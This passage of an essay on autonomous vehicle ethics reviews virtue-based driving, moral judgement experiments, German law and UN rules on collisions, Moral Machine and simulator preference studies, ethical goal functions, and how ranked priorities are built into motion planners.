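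Gibea and Uszkai propose training autonomous vehicles as "digital duplicates" of drivers. The term usually means a partial digital recreation of a real person, but these duplicates would copy an idealised version of the median driver in a particular place. The people who prepare the training data would label examples of wise driving for the network to learn from. A vehicle in Cairo would learn different habits from one in New York. Gibea and Uszkai consider this especially important for end-to-end systems.

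A common habit could be mistaken for a virtue. Gibea and Uszkai reply that they would copy only virtuous behaviour, and that pedestrians and cyclists should also have a say in the design. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it leaves the hardest decision to whoever labels the data. Suppose the median driver in a city leaves 80 centimetres when passing cyclists. The ideal driver might leave 1.5 metres and wait whenever there is no room, which would slow the traffic behind. A labeller who chooses between the two makes the same trade-off as an engineer who sets weights in a cost function, but the labeller's choice is harder for others to find afterwards.

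Fraade-Blanar and colleagues distinguish empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what drivers will do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what drivers ought to do. People in a town may expect cars to roll through a stop sign and still think that cars should stop. The researchers define good driving mainly by normative expectations, and add a category for behaviour that could improve traffic over time, even if nobody demands it yet.

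### Two junctions in Bucharest

Gibea and Uszkai illustrate driving phronesis with two real junctions. At one, a three-lane road widens to four lanes. Lanes 3 and 4 are for turning right, and at rush hour the traffic waiting to turn fills lanes 2 and 3. Where the road widens, most cars in lane 2 and some in lane 3 move into lane 4. No rule gives either group priority. Many conscientious drivers queue in lane 3, see the drivers from lane 2 as free-riders and sometimes block their way.

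A wise driver would be more tolerant. Lane 2 gives the turning traffic more room to queue, so using it may help the junction as a whole, although it delays people who want to go straight on. After several years, the authorities effectively made the free-riders' route official by installing a barrier that keeps lane 3 traffic in its lane and lets cars from lane 2 move freely into lane 4.

At the other junction, drivers going straight on cross a painted island to reach a new lane early, which frees space for the cars beside them. Gibea and Uszkai think this is safe and call the drivers who do it wise. They say drivers should not cross a second painted island, closer to the intersection, because it is dangerous.

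A planner that ranks safety first, traffic law second and traffic flow third, and treats small differences in risk as ties, will never cross either island. Crossing is illegal, and law ranks above flow. If flow ranks above law, the planner will cross the safe island and avoid the dangerous one, as a wise driver would, but it will also drive through a red light at an empty crossroads. To get the wise driver's behaviour in both places, someone would have to write an exception for the safe island or add accepted local customs to the ranking.

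The examples are weaker as evidence about ethics. Gibea and Uszkai did not measure traffic flow or crashes at either junction or train a vehicle, and they call both cases "non-moral dilemmas". The cases show that local knowledge can help traffic move. A harder test would be a town where drivers habitually fail to stop for people waiting at crossings, because a vehicle that followed local custom there would endanger pedestrians.

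### Behaving virtuously and being virtuous

Constantinescu and Crisp argue that a machine can behave virtuously without being virtuous. Gibea and Uszkai explain that, on this view, a virtuous agent does the right thing for the right reasons and in the right circumstances. A driver may stop for a child because she cares what happens to him. An autonomous vehicle that stops in the same place applies a pattern from its training data, without experiencing the situation or caring about the child.

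Gibea and Uszkai accept this, but reply that real virtue is too high a standard and that a vehicle that behaves as if it were wise could still solve many traffic problems. They call this ability "functional" driving phronesis.

The reply is good enough for the child in the road, because a stop protects him whatever caused it. But reasons also affect behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Suppose building work has moved a school's entrance to a side street with no signs or railings. A driver who slows down near schools because she cares about children will slow down there too, but a network that has learned to slow down near signs and railings may not. Engineers can test for this by changing the surroundings in simulation and checking whether the vehicle still slows down.

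In an earlier proposal, Kulicki, Musielewicz and Trypuz compared machine learning to habituation, the repeated practice through which Aristotle thought people acquire virtues. Gibea and Uszkai find this helpful as an account of training but reject the idea that the vehicle itself could become virtuous. The philosopher Sven Nyholm instead suggests designing cars that help their users act carefully and responsibly. That advice is less useful for driverless taxis, whose passengers have little to do except get in and out safely.

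### Whether virtues can be ranked

In 2020, Gerdes, one of the two engineers who rewrote Asimov's laws for cars, proposed building virtues such as care, civility, courage and flexibility into the development of automated vehicles. According to Gibea and Uszkai, he acknowledged that virtue ethics lacks the explicit criteria for traffic that other theories offer.

A lexicographic ranking would distort these virtues. If care came first and meant the lowest possible risk to others, courage would hardly ever affect the vehicle's choices. The ranking also needs a score for each virtue that should always be as low, or as high, as possible. Aristotle described courage as a mean between cowardice and recklessness, so a vehicle can have too much or too little of it. A designer could score the distance from the right amount, but that amount changes with the traffic, and working it out takes practical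 wisdom.

Ranking virtues can still help with specific conflicts between two of them. Suppose a driver is waiting to turn across the autonomous vehicle's lane. Stopping to let her through would be civil, but she might then turn into the path of a motorcyclist she cannot see coming up alongside the vehicle. Care should come before civility here, and a rule saying so would be easy to defend.

The planner would need something to measure in place of each virtue. The measures of smoothness, efficiency and defensiveness in this table come from studies that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues review, and the others are illustrations:

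| Quality | What software could measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Speed and clearance near pedestrians and cyclists | Driving very slowly can create danger behind the vehicle |
| Civility | How often other people brake or swerve because of the vehicle | The figure also falls when the roads are empty |
| Courage | The smallest gap the vehicle accepts when joining traffic | A small gap may be reckless |
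| Smoothness | Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes | An emergency stop for a child counts as a fault |
| Efficiency | Progress along the route compared with a daily average | Hurrying past a crossing improves the score |
| Defensiveness | How often the vehicle brakes or accelerates hard | Other people's sudden moves also raise the count |

Researchers also disagree about which qualities make for good driving. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues found studies that describe it as courteous, assertive, compliant or adaptable, and these qualities can conflict. Under ISO 39003, an international standard on ethics for autonomous vehicles, vehicles should show "respect and kindness", which the same researchers consider laudable but of little practical use.

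An engineer could avoid scoring qualities separately by comparing the vehicle with a model of a careful driver. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping includes two such models. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues report that when Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman checked both against recordings of human driving, one model generally reacted to hazards later than the human drivers and the other reacted earlier. A vehicle could therefore be more careful than one official model and less careful than the other.

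### Character, rules and outcomes

Dubljević and Racine proposed the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model in 2014 as a general account of moral judgement. According to the model, people judge the agent's character and intentions, the deed itself, and its consequences. These three components draw on virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, respectively. *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) suggested programming vehicles with the model instead of a single theory such as utilitarianism.

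*Morality on the road*, a 2025 study by Pflanzer and colleagues, gives two easy cases. In the first, an observant ambulance driver carefully takes a burned patient to hospital, and the patient recovers. All three components are good, so people should find the conduct acceptable. In the second, a terrorist drives into pedestrians and kills several, so all three components are bad. Mixed cases are harder because the verdict depends on how much each component counts, and the model does not rank the components in a fixed order.

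*Moral Complexity in Traffic* (Cecchini and Dubljevic, 2025) adapts the model to driving software. Its taxonomy covers driving style, compliance with traffic rules, and the distribution of risk, which correspond to agent, deed and consequence. Each part has its own ethical settings. For example, a regulator could fix how a vehicle distributes risk and let the operator choose between a gentle and a brisk driving style.

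However, the parts are not fully independent. A brisk driving style means smaller gaps and later braking, which puts more risk on the people nearby. An operator who could choose only the style would still change how risk is distributed.

*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on ordinary driving that tested how much each component matters. In one scenario, a mother who is either caring or abusive drives her child to school. She either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision.

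The first experiment involved 457 professional ethicists, who either read the stories or watched them as animated clips. In the second, 146 students watched clips on a 360-degree screen. Participants rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10, and the table shows how many points a good version of each component added compared with a bad one. The figures for students are their personal ratings:

| Component | Ethicists, written stories | Ethicists, video | Students, 360-degree video |
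|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: good or bad character | 1.06 | 3.72 | 3.27 |
| Deed: rule followed or broken | −1.37 | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| Consequence: no collision or collision | 1.97 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

An engineer who based a ranking on the written stories would put consequences first, while one who used either set of videos would put character first. Ethicists who read the stories preferred drivers who broke the rules, and Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation for this. The 0.13 for consequences in the ethicists' videos was too small to distinguish from zero.

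Character had the most consistent effect, but the scenarios may exaggerate it. The bad drivers included an abusive parent and a man who was violent towards animals, and the clips opened with striking scenes of their cruelty. All the drivers were human. An autonomous vehicle has no private life, so observers could judge its "character" only from how it accelerates, brakes and gives way. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that developers could make driving style reflect good character, but they want to confirm the findings in first-person experiments before recommending this.

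The researchers also asked participants which moral theory they favoured, but their answers did not significantly change how much the components counted in either experiment. NC State (2025) reports the same result for *Morality on the road*. Cecchini and colleagues conclude that ethicists with different theories tend to agree about everyday traffic, which would make it easier to choose a shared setting for vehicles.

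This agreement is encouraging, though it may partly reflect how the researchers measured people's moral theories. Students whose answers leaned towards deontology rated rule-breaking slightly higher than rule-following, the opposite of what their theory would suggest. The scenarios also involved no serious injuries, so the agreement may not hold where the theories conflict most sharply.

### How experts would pass a cyclist

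For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) contacted 35 experts and interviewed 18 about a driving decision without an obvious answer. The thirteen categories of reasons mentioned earlier come from these interviews. Twelve of the interviewees worked in universities and six in industry, in fields including motion planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology. The participant table lists four countries (the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel), although the text mentions seven.

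In online interviews planned to last 45 to 60 minutes, the experts first said what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They then watched a video of an automated vehicle behind a cyclist who was travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines prohibited crossing into the opposite lane, which was empty at that moment, and no safe passing zone was in sight. The passenger had an important meeting and would arrive on time only if the vehicle kept up its speed. The researchers asked what would happen next and why, coded the answers separately, and met to resolve their disagreements.

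Experts who expected the vehicle to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Those who expected it to overtake gave a wider range of reasons, including punctuality, comfort and the frustration of drivers behind it. Some experts also said what the vehicle should do. Only one, a specialist in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, said explicitly that it should follow the cyclist. Several others thought it should overtake even if that meant crossing the lines, because a slow vehicle could disrupt traffic, increase emissions and create new risks.

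Suryana and colleagues found a rough order in these answers. The experts put safety first and treated it as non-negotiable. Efficiency and comfort were secondary, and the experts usually mentioned them alongside safety. They thought the vehicle should obey the law by default but could depart from it when obeying would defeat more important aims and the departure was safe.

The order is tentative because the researchers inferred it from explanations of what the vehicle would do and from opinions that some experts volunteered. The researchers also asked the experts to rank the interests of the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker, but left those answers for a later paper. Several experts expected a human driver to take control and overtake, which is impossible in an autonomous vehicle as defined here. One expert pointed out that British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling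 below 10 miles per hour, so there might be no conflict with the law at those speeds.

The experts who favoured overtaking also seem to have used "safety first" to mean that the manoeuvre must be safe enough, after which efficiency and comfort could outweigh a traffic rule. A strict lexicographic ranking would instead keep the vehicle behind the cyclist for as long as overtaking was even slightly riskier. The experts' approach combines a safety threshold with a subsequent judgement about the circumstances, much as Gibea and Uszkai's wise driver does at the painted island.

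The law may not allow so much discretion. Under the 2022 California regulations that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote, manufacturers must certify that their vehicles are designed to obey traffic law except when breaking it is necessary to make someone safer. This exception would not cover crossing a double yellow line to reach a meeting on time. It might cover crossing the line to prevent a dangerous queue, but the manufacturer would need evidence that the queue was more dangerous than the overtaking.

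Three experts mentioned that a cyclist may feel uncomfortable with a car close behind, and treated this as a reason to overtake. The vehicle could also relieve the cyclist by dropping back a few metres. This would break no rule and would barely delay the passenger, because the vehicle is already travelling at the cyclist's speed. But a ranking can select this manoeuvre only if the planner has included it among the options.

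## Who decides the order

The experts who watched a vehicle follow a cyclist disagreed about what it should do, and somebody has to settle such disagreements before a planner can apply a ranking. Users could choose their own settings, or lawmakers could impose an order, which may draw on what members of the public choose in surveys, driving simulators and group discussions. The manufacturer sets the order if nobody else does.

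### The German ethics code

Germany passed the first comprehensive national law on vehicles that drive themselves within set conditions. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, trace its ethical content to a code that a national commission published in 2017. The commission included former constitutional court judges, ethicists and representatives of religious denominations. Several of its rules bear on a ranking:

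- Human life comes before animals and property.
- In an unavoidable collision, the vehicle may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

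The commission also thought that expecting people to sacrifice themselves was incompatible with human dignity, according to *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018). A vehicle that followed the code would therefore not sacrifice its occupants.

The code ranks human life above animals and property, and it adds constraints that ban using personal features and sacrificing uninvolved people. The eight concerns of Millan Blanquel and colleagues also place animals and objects last, but they give special protection to children and incapacitated people inside the vehicle, which does not fit the code.

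The rule about numbers is the hardest to apply. It could be read as distinguishing decisions made before a trip from those made during a collision. Before a trip, nobody knows who will be in danger, so software that reduces injuries overall lowers everyone's risk. During a collision, the people in danger are particular individuals, and killing one to save two offsets that person against the others. But the same code can fall under both descriptions, because an instruction to steer towards the smaller group, which is general when an engineer writes it, offsets particular victims when a vehicle carries it out.

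### What became law

The German act of July 2021 requires a remote human supervisor who can switch the vehicle off and approve certain manoeuvres. It also requires a collision-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. The system is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority. Legal interests are things the law protects, such as life, health and property.
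3. If it cannot avoid endangering human life, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

The act's provision is much shorter than the code. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the act does not define "personal characteristic". If a vehicle must hit either a jaywalker or someone crossing lawfully, it is unclear whether obeying the law counts as a characteristic, as age and gender presumably do. It is also unclear whether the vehicle may consider how many people it would hit. The researchers think the act more plausibly bans offsetting lives, given the constitutional court's past rulings, but they want the state to say so. In their view, companies lack the moral legitimacy to settle such questions.

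The act names only the top item of its ranking and leaves the rest to a judgement of importance. It also sets no threshold for small risks. A strict lexicographic reading would require a vehicle to break a cyclist's leg with certainty to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone else. Courts would probably reject that reading, but a programmer needs to know which reading to use instead.

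### When a vehicle may swerve

United Nations Regulation 157, which is binding in the European Union, sets more specific conditions for swerving to avoid an imminent collision (Hölzer 2025, in *Enter Technico*). The manoeuvre must be at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users. It must not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the vehicle's predicted path, or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

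The regulation covers automated lane-keeping systems that still need a human ready to take over. Hölzer notes that this hardly matters in an emergency, because nobody can usefully take over moments before a crash.

In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out, these conditions lead the vehicle to brake in lane, because swerving into the barrier is more dangerous for the occupant than braking, and swerving into the parked car would cause a collision with another vehicle. However, hitting the parked car would be far safer for the pedestrian.

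If the planner knew these risks, braking would be hard to defend, but Hölzer argues that planners rarely do. Other people may react unpredictably to a swerving vehicle, and a vehicle that leaves the road may roll over or hit something its sensors missed. He concludes that braking should be the default until software can estimate these dangers reliably. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate. A braking default would suit manufacturers because it is simple to build and explain, but it is still a sensible rule for a planner with poor information. The case for it weakens as the information improves.

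The 2022 California regulations also contain a partial order, ranking safety above traffic law without specifying whose safety comes first.

### The Moral Machine

Public opinion could fill some of these gaps. The best-known attempt to collect it is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors which of two groups an autonomous vehicle should spare in an unavoidable crash. In 2018, Awad and colleagues published results from 40 million decisions, made in ten languages by millions of people in 233 countries and territories.

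The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers sorted countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for the young was much stronger in the Southern cluster than in the Eastern one. All three clusters showed a similar, moderate preference for sparing people who obeyed the law. Too few people took part in Africa for a separate African cluster to emerge.

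The researchers hoped the data would contribute to global principles for machine ethics. The main objection comes from human rights law. The European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's life, without discrimination on grounds such as sex, race or birth. If a country let vehicles always hit the older person because most respondents preferred this, its law would protect older people's lives less.

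This is a strong objection to ranking people by age, gender or status. It is weaker against sparing humans over animals or more lives over fewer, because neither preference gives a class of people a lower value. Critics also argue that each person in a dilemma would have an even chance of survival without such programming, and that the programming removes this chance for one group. But the chances are rarely even without it, because a default such as braking in lane also favors some people over others.

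A popular ranking would not necessarily protect a manufacturer in court. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done. The UK Supreme Court has held that a party cannot prove this by calling ordinary people to testify about how they would have acted.

The website's format may also have exaggerated some preferences, because visitors had to favour one side. Bigman and Gray ran a study with fewer than 1,000 participants that let people choose equal treatment instead. Hölzer reports that the share who wanted to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. For age, 61.1% chose equal treatment. Only the preference for people who obeyed the law kept a majority, at 53.1%.

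The result for numbers of lives is disputed. In a 2025 book on regulating such dilemmas, Paulo and Kirchmair write that 81.6% still wanted to save more lives and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that the two figures appear to be swapped. If he is right, one of the book's main empirical claims loses much of its support.

### Choices in a driving simulator

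Bergmann and colleagues report further results from the virtual-reality experiment in which some drivers chose to go over a cliff. Participants drove at 36 kilometres per hour and had four seconds to choose a lane before the software took back control. The screen went black just before each collision.

Age had a large effect. About 90% of participants spared a child over an adult or an elderly person, and 72% spared an adult over an elderly person. Posture mattered too. 62% spared a kneeling adult over a standing one, perhaps because the kneeling adult's head was lower and he seemed easier to injure.

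Researchers can summarise choices like these on a value-of-life scale, which gives each kind of person, animal or object a single number. The further apart two numbers are, the more consistently drivers would be expected to spare the one with the higher number. The age results fit such a scale only roughly. The odds were 9 to 1 for sparing a child over an adult, and about 2.6 to 1 for sparing an adult over an elderly person. These odds multiply on a standard scale of this kind, so the expected odds of sparing a child over an elderly person are about 23 to 1, or 96%. The observed figure was about 90%.

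Even a scale that fitted perfectly would describe drivers' choices without justifying them, and the German code forbids several of those choices:

| Choice | What drivers did | German ethics code | German act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit one person instead of two, four or six | 95% of trials | Bans offsetting victims, but may allow general programming to reduce injuries | Unclear |
| Spare a child instead of an adult | About 90% | Prohibited | Prohibited if age is a personal characteristic |
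| Swerve onto the pavement and hit one person to save a group | About 90% | Prohibited, because the person is uninvolved | Unclear |
| Go over a cliff to save a group | 52% for two people, about 70% for five or more | Cannot be expected of anyone | Unclear |

The pavement result may be weak evidence about fairness, because participants did not know whether the people in the road had been careless. Bergmann and colleagues suggest testing cases where this is explicit. Participants treated hitting a person in the other lane only slightly differently from hitting one on the pavement, which suggests that, with seconds to decide, they mostly counted people.

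### From choices to an ethical goal function

A ranking of people is only one thing researchers can extract from choices. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, want a formula that also covers blame, legality and other concerns. They use augmented utilitarianism, a framework that Aliman and Kester introduced in 2019. It scores features of the person harmed, the action and the agent, and lets society determine how much each one matters. The resulting formula is an ethical goal function, which in its simplest form is

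U(x) = w₁u₁(A₁(x)) + w₂u₂(A₂(x)) + …

Here x is a possible outcome, each A is an attribute such as physical harm, each u turns an attribute into a score, and each w is a weight. This is a cost function with the sign reversed, so the planner picks the highest total.

The framework leaves open which weights are right. A government body or legislature would appoint people to represent society, and their answers would determine the weights. Whoever chooses these representatives therefore also has power over the ranking. In the researchers' first test, the representatives were 100 people aged 18 to 34, recruited on a university campus. They rated how relevant various attributes were to traffic scenarios and proposed adding environmental harm and energy efficiency.

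Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, then estimated weights for six attributes:

- **Physical harm**, from none to death
- **Psychological harm** to the victim or people close to them
- **Moral responsibility**, meaning how far the person harmed had caused the danger
- **Fair innings**, meaning how much of a full life that person had already lived
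- **Legality** of what the vehicle does
- **Environmental harm**

The researchers recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus and excluded two after attention checks. Most were students, and 80% were aged 18 to 24. Each person answered 24 of 30 written scenarios by choosing one of two actions, each described by the six attributes, or declining both. Both actions led to serious injury or death in the 12 critical scenarios, and to minor injury or none in the 18 non-critical ones.

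The finished function is a lexicographic rule with two stages. The first sorts actions into two broad bands of physical harm. If one action risks serious injury or death and the other at most a minor injury, the vehicle takes the less harmful one. If both fall in the same band, the vehicle uses a weighted sum, with one set of weights for critical situations and another for the rest.

The main experiment did not test the top of that order. Every scenario kept both actions in the same harm group, so no participant had to choose between a death and a minor injury. The researchers took the rule from a ten-person pilot, in which physical harm had dominated people's choices.

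The weights below come from the experiment. Higher is better, and only differences within a column are meaningful, because each model sets its own scale:

| Attribute | Critical situations | Non-critical situations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Serious injury 0.46, death −0.70 | None 1.09, minor injury −0.03 |
| Severe psychological trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Person harmed bore no responsibility | −1.90 | −0.72 |
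| Person harmed had lived very little of their life | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| Severe breach of traffic law | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| High environmental harm | −0.60 | −1.00 |

Some of these weights have disturbing consequences. Suppose a vehicle must either kill a pedestrian who was fully responsible for the danger or seriously injure one who was not responsible at all, and everything else is equal. The death scores −0.70, because full responsibility is the baseline and adds nothing. The injury scores 0.46 − 1.90 = −1.44. The vehicle therefore kills the pedestrian at fault, and the model predicts that about 68% of people would make the same choice. A lawful manoeuvre that kills someone also scores higher than a severe breach of traffic law that seriously injures someone (0.46 − 1.87 = −1.41).

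Both results conflict with the German act's priority for human life, and they are hard to reconcile with what the participants said afterwards. All of them thought physical harm should always count. Only 13% said this about legality, and 21% thought legality should never count.

The data may not support such precise comparisons. Many of the estimated weights were strongly correlated (13 pairs in the critical model and 30 in the non-critical one), which makes it hard to tell how much each attribute contributed. Oddly, harming someone who had lived part of their life received a larger penalty in critical situations (−1.77) than harming someone who had lived very little of it (−1.30). Gros and colleagues dropped or merged some of the correlated terms before testing how well the models predicted new choices.

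These simplified models predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. The original models had fit scores of 0.43 and 0.46 on a measure where random choice among the three answers scores zero. But participants declined both actions only 3.4% of the time, and a model based only on that rate would score about 0.26.

Participants also disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues reasonably attribute this more to real moral disagreement than to carelessness. If so, the average weights may describe a compromise view that few participants hold.

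The function also cannot settle conflicts between occupants and other road users, because none of its attributes covers who is inside the vehicle. Some participants asked for harm to occupants to be added. The researchers plan to show people simulated decisions along with the reasons for them, and to revise the function in response. The current version proves, as they claim, that such a function can be derived from real choices, but its weights are not yet ready to install.

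### Letting people argue

Surveys record people's first answers, which may depend on how they see the problem. In one scenario, a truck driver faces a head-on crash with a car that has carelessly changed lanes. The truck driver can brake and turn, suffering a minor injury while the careless driver dies, or leave the road and be seriously hurt while everyone else is unharmed. People may choose to leave the road if they see this as a question of reducing harm, but may not if they see it as one of self-preservation.

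Rhim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, use this scenario to explain a four-stage framework in which people frame the issue, react intuitively, reason about it, and form an intention. Their moral outlook, income, education, culture and driving experience affect this process, as does how serious the situation seems to them. Seriousness includes the size and probability of the harm and how close people feel to the victims.

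The framework is a set of hypotheses drawn from earlier research, and some predict opposing effects. Rhim and colleagues expect people with higher incomes to believe more firmly in universal moral rules and people with more education to believe in them less, though they note that income tends to rise with education. They also decline to say how vehicles ought to behave. Their most useful point for policy is that wealthier people will probably adopt autonomous vehicles first, so these early adopters' reactions may shape the software before anyone else's. A fair procedure would have to seek out the views of people who walk, cycle or cannot afford the vehicles.

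In *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Saarinen (2024) tested whether discussion changes people's answers. Five people first gave their views on five dilemmas in individual interviews. They then met online for 72 minutes to defend their answers under the rules of discourse ethics. This approach, associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, treats a rule as justified if everyone could agree to it in a rational discussion. The group settled any remaining disagreements by majority vote.

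Three of the five participants had originally favoured sparing a child over an elderly person. After the discussion, four opposed any ranking by age. They were persuaded by the argument that a vehicle able to classify strangers instantly would need a database that invaded everyone's privacy. That is a good argument against ranking by profession or criminal record, but a weaker one against ranking by age, since software can guess from a person's height on camera that they are a child. The participants' opposition to ranking by age may be defensible even if privacy is a poor reason for it.

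They also rejected minimising total harm. The rules that Saarinen drew from the discussion amount to this order:

1. Do not direct harm at anyone outside the original situation.
2. Direct unavoidable harm towards whoever is legally responsible for the danger.
3. If nobody else is responsible, let the vehicle's user bear it.

The participants valued predictability because pedestrians who know these rules can stay safe by obeying the law, whereas a vehicle that minimises harm might swerve at anyone. Agreement was weakest on the first rule. Three of the five would let the vehicle hit three pedestrians in its path to avoid an uninvolved bystander, and nobody changed their mind. In the Osnabrück simulator, by contrast, about 90% of choices spared the larger group.

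The rule about responsibility is harsher than it sounds, because a child who runs into the road may be the cause of the danger, and a moment's carelessness does not deserve death. A vehicle also cannot investigate legal fault in a fraction of a second, so its behaviour would be less predictable than one would expect from the rule. Saarinen recognises that making the user bear harm by default conflicts with the German commission's view of self-sacrifice, although the thesis attributes several of the commission's statements to the act.

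Saarinen's five participants, most of whom probably had a university degree, cannot represent the public. But their support for ranking people by age fell when they had to defend it, and support also fell in Bigman and Gray's study when participants could choose equal treatment. In the simulator, the 90% who spared the child did not have to defend their choice and could not choose equal treatment.

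### From what people prefer to what a vehicle should do

A survey alone cannot show that a ranking is right, because a majority can prefer something unjust. Bergmann and colleagues accept this but argue that preferences can still reveal where a principle needs reconsidering. They favour reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. For instance, a principle that forbids swerving onto an empty pavement to save a child should probably change. But if people would sacrifice a stranger for being old, perhaps they should revise that judgement and keep the principle it conflicts with.

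Paulo and Kirchmair apply a version of this method to policy. As Hölzer explains, they give a rule more support the better it matches public preferences and established moral theories, and use human rights to break ties. The public is divided on whether to consider age. Kantian ethics forbids it, while utilitarianism may favour the young because they have more life ahead of them. The human right to equal treatment breaks the tie against using age.

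Hölzer supports adding human rights but finds the balancing of preferences and theories underspecified. He also notes that human rights may rule out bad options without identifying a single good one.

Another problem is that the method uses human rights only as a tie-breaker, which puts them last in a lexicographic ranking. If most people and most moral theories favoured a discriminatory rule, there would be no tie, and human rights would not affect the decision. They would protect minorities better as a constraint that lawmakers apply before anyone counts preferences, as the German code does by prohibiting distinctions based on personal features.

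The public would still have to decide questions that human rights do not settle, such as how much extra risk occupants should accept to spare a pedestrian, or how certain a planner must be before it swerves. Representative groups could debate these limits using realistic estimates of the risks, including the chance that the software is wrong.

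## Building a ranking into the vehicle's decision system

Engineers can build a ranking of priorities into the planner, into a separate layer, or into the training of a neural network, and the choice affects what the ranking can do. If avoiding pedestrians ranks above staying in lane, a planner with this priority built in uses it from the start of its search for a path. A separate layer can apply the priority only to the paths it receives, so it can't find a better one. Training changes how the network tends to behave, but doesn't guarantee that it will follow the priority in situations unlike the training examples.

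### Constraints and costs inside the planner

Gerdes and Thornton designed their collision rules for a controller that repeatedly solves an optimisation problem. In the version called model predictive control, the software predicts where different steering commands would take the car over a short period, finds the best sequence, carries out the first part and starts again with new measurements. The search begins with a cost function:

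J = C₁(e₁² + e₂² + …) + C₂(|δ₂ − δ₁| + |δ₃ − δ₂| + …)

Each e is the distance between the car's predicted position and the path it should follow, and each δ is a steering angle. C₁ penalises straying from the path, and C₂ penalises abrupt steering. If engineers raise C₂, the car steers more gently but strays further from the middle of its lane.

Engineers could add collisions to this sum with an enormous weight. But when one cost is many times larger than the others, the controller can produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. Gerdes and Thornton therefore divide the car's goals and duties between constraints and costs:

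| Goal or duty | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Stay within the limits of the engine, brakes and turning circle | Constraint |
| Avoid pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and objects | Constraints, ranked in case no path meets them all |
| Obey traffic law, such as a double yellow line | Cost, or a constraint that the planner can relax |
| Keep moving, follow the lane and steer smoothly | Costs |

The ranking matters when every path would break a collision rule. The planner can then break a rule at a price, using a slack variable, which measures how far a path breaks it. A common way to write this is:

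total cost = J + W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + W₃s₃

Here s₁ measures how far the path breaks the rule about pedestrians and cyclists, s₂ does the same for other vehicles, and s₃ for other objects. W₁ is much larger than W₂, which is much larger than W₃. If a collision-free path exists and the weights are large enough, all three slack variables stay at zero. Otherwise, the weights determine which rule the path breaks.

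These weights, like other large weights, only approximate a strict ranking, because a big breach of a lower rule can still outweigh a tiny breach of a higher one. Moving the weights further apart makes this rarer but brings back the problem of extreme commands.

Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car that meets an obstacle in its lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and blocks the traffic behind it. If crossing the centre line carries a low penalty, as in a passing zone, the car goes around on the left when no traffic is coming. Where poor visibility makes passing dangerous, they would keep that penalty high and let the car use the shoulder if doing so is safe.

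The penalty for crossing a painted line can therefore vary from place to place. A map could assign a low penalty to the safe painted island in Bucharest and a high penalty to the dangerous one, although someone would have to assess each island.

Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested these ideas on a real vehicle with a model predictive steering controller. The vehicle drove along an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line, and the experiments showed how different design choices changed its behaviour. Thornton drew on virtue ethics to help set the relative weights of following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. Gerdes and Thornton had suggested that an automated taxi might give more weight to comfort, as a good chauffeur would, while an ambulance might stay further from pedestrians.

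Thornton also developed a speed controller for pedestrian crossings. The vehicle cannot observe whether a pedestrian intends to cross, so the software keeps an estimate of the probability that she will and uses it to choose how hard to brake or accelerate. Thornton developed the controller in two rounds of value sensitive design, a method for turning human values into engineering requirements, and tested it in real time on a closed course.

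Gerdes and Thornton observe that every autonomous vehicle they knew of had an emergency stop button that returned control to a person, which in effect ranks human commands above the collision rules. Asimov's laws use the opposite order. In a driverless taxi nobody is ready to take over, so a passenger could use the button only to request a stop. The designers would still have to decide how the vehicle should respond if a passenger pressed it with a lorry close behind.

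### Spreading risk among road users

Under the collision rules, a path either causes a crash or avoids one. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that uses probabilities instead. The planner generates many paths and estimates the risk each one poses to each road user. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner calculates the probability of a collision from these predictions.

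The harm estimate depends mainly on how much a crash would change each party's speed:

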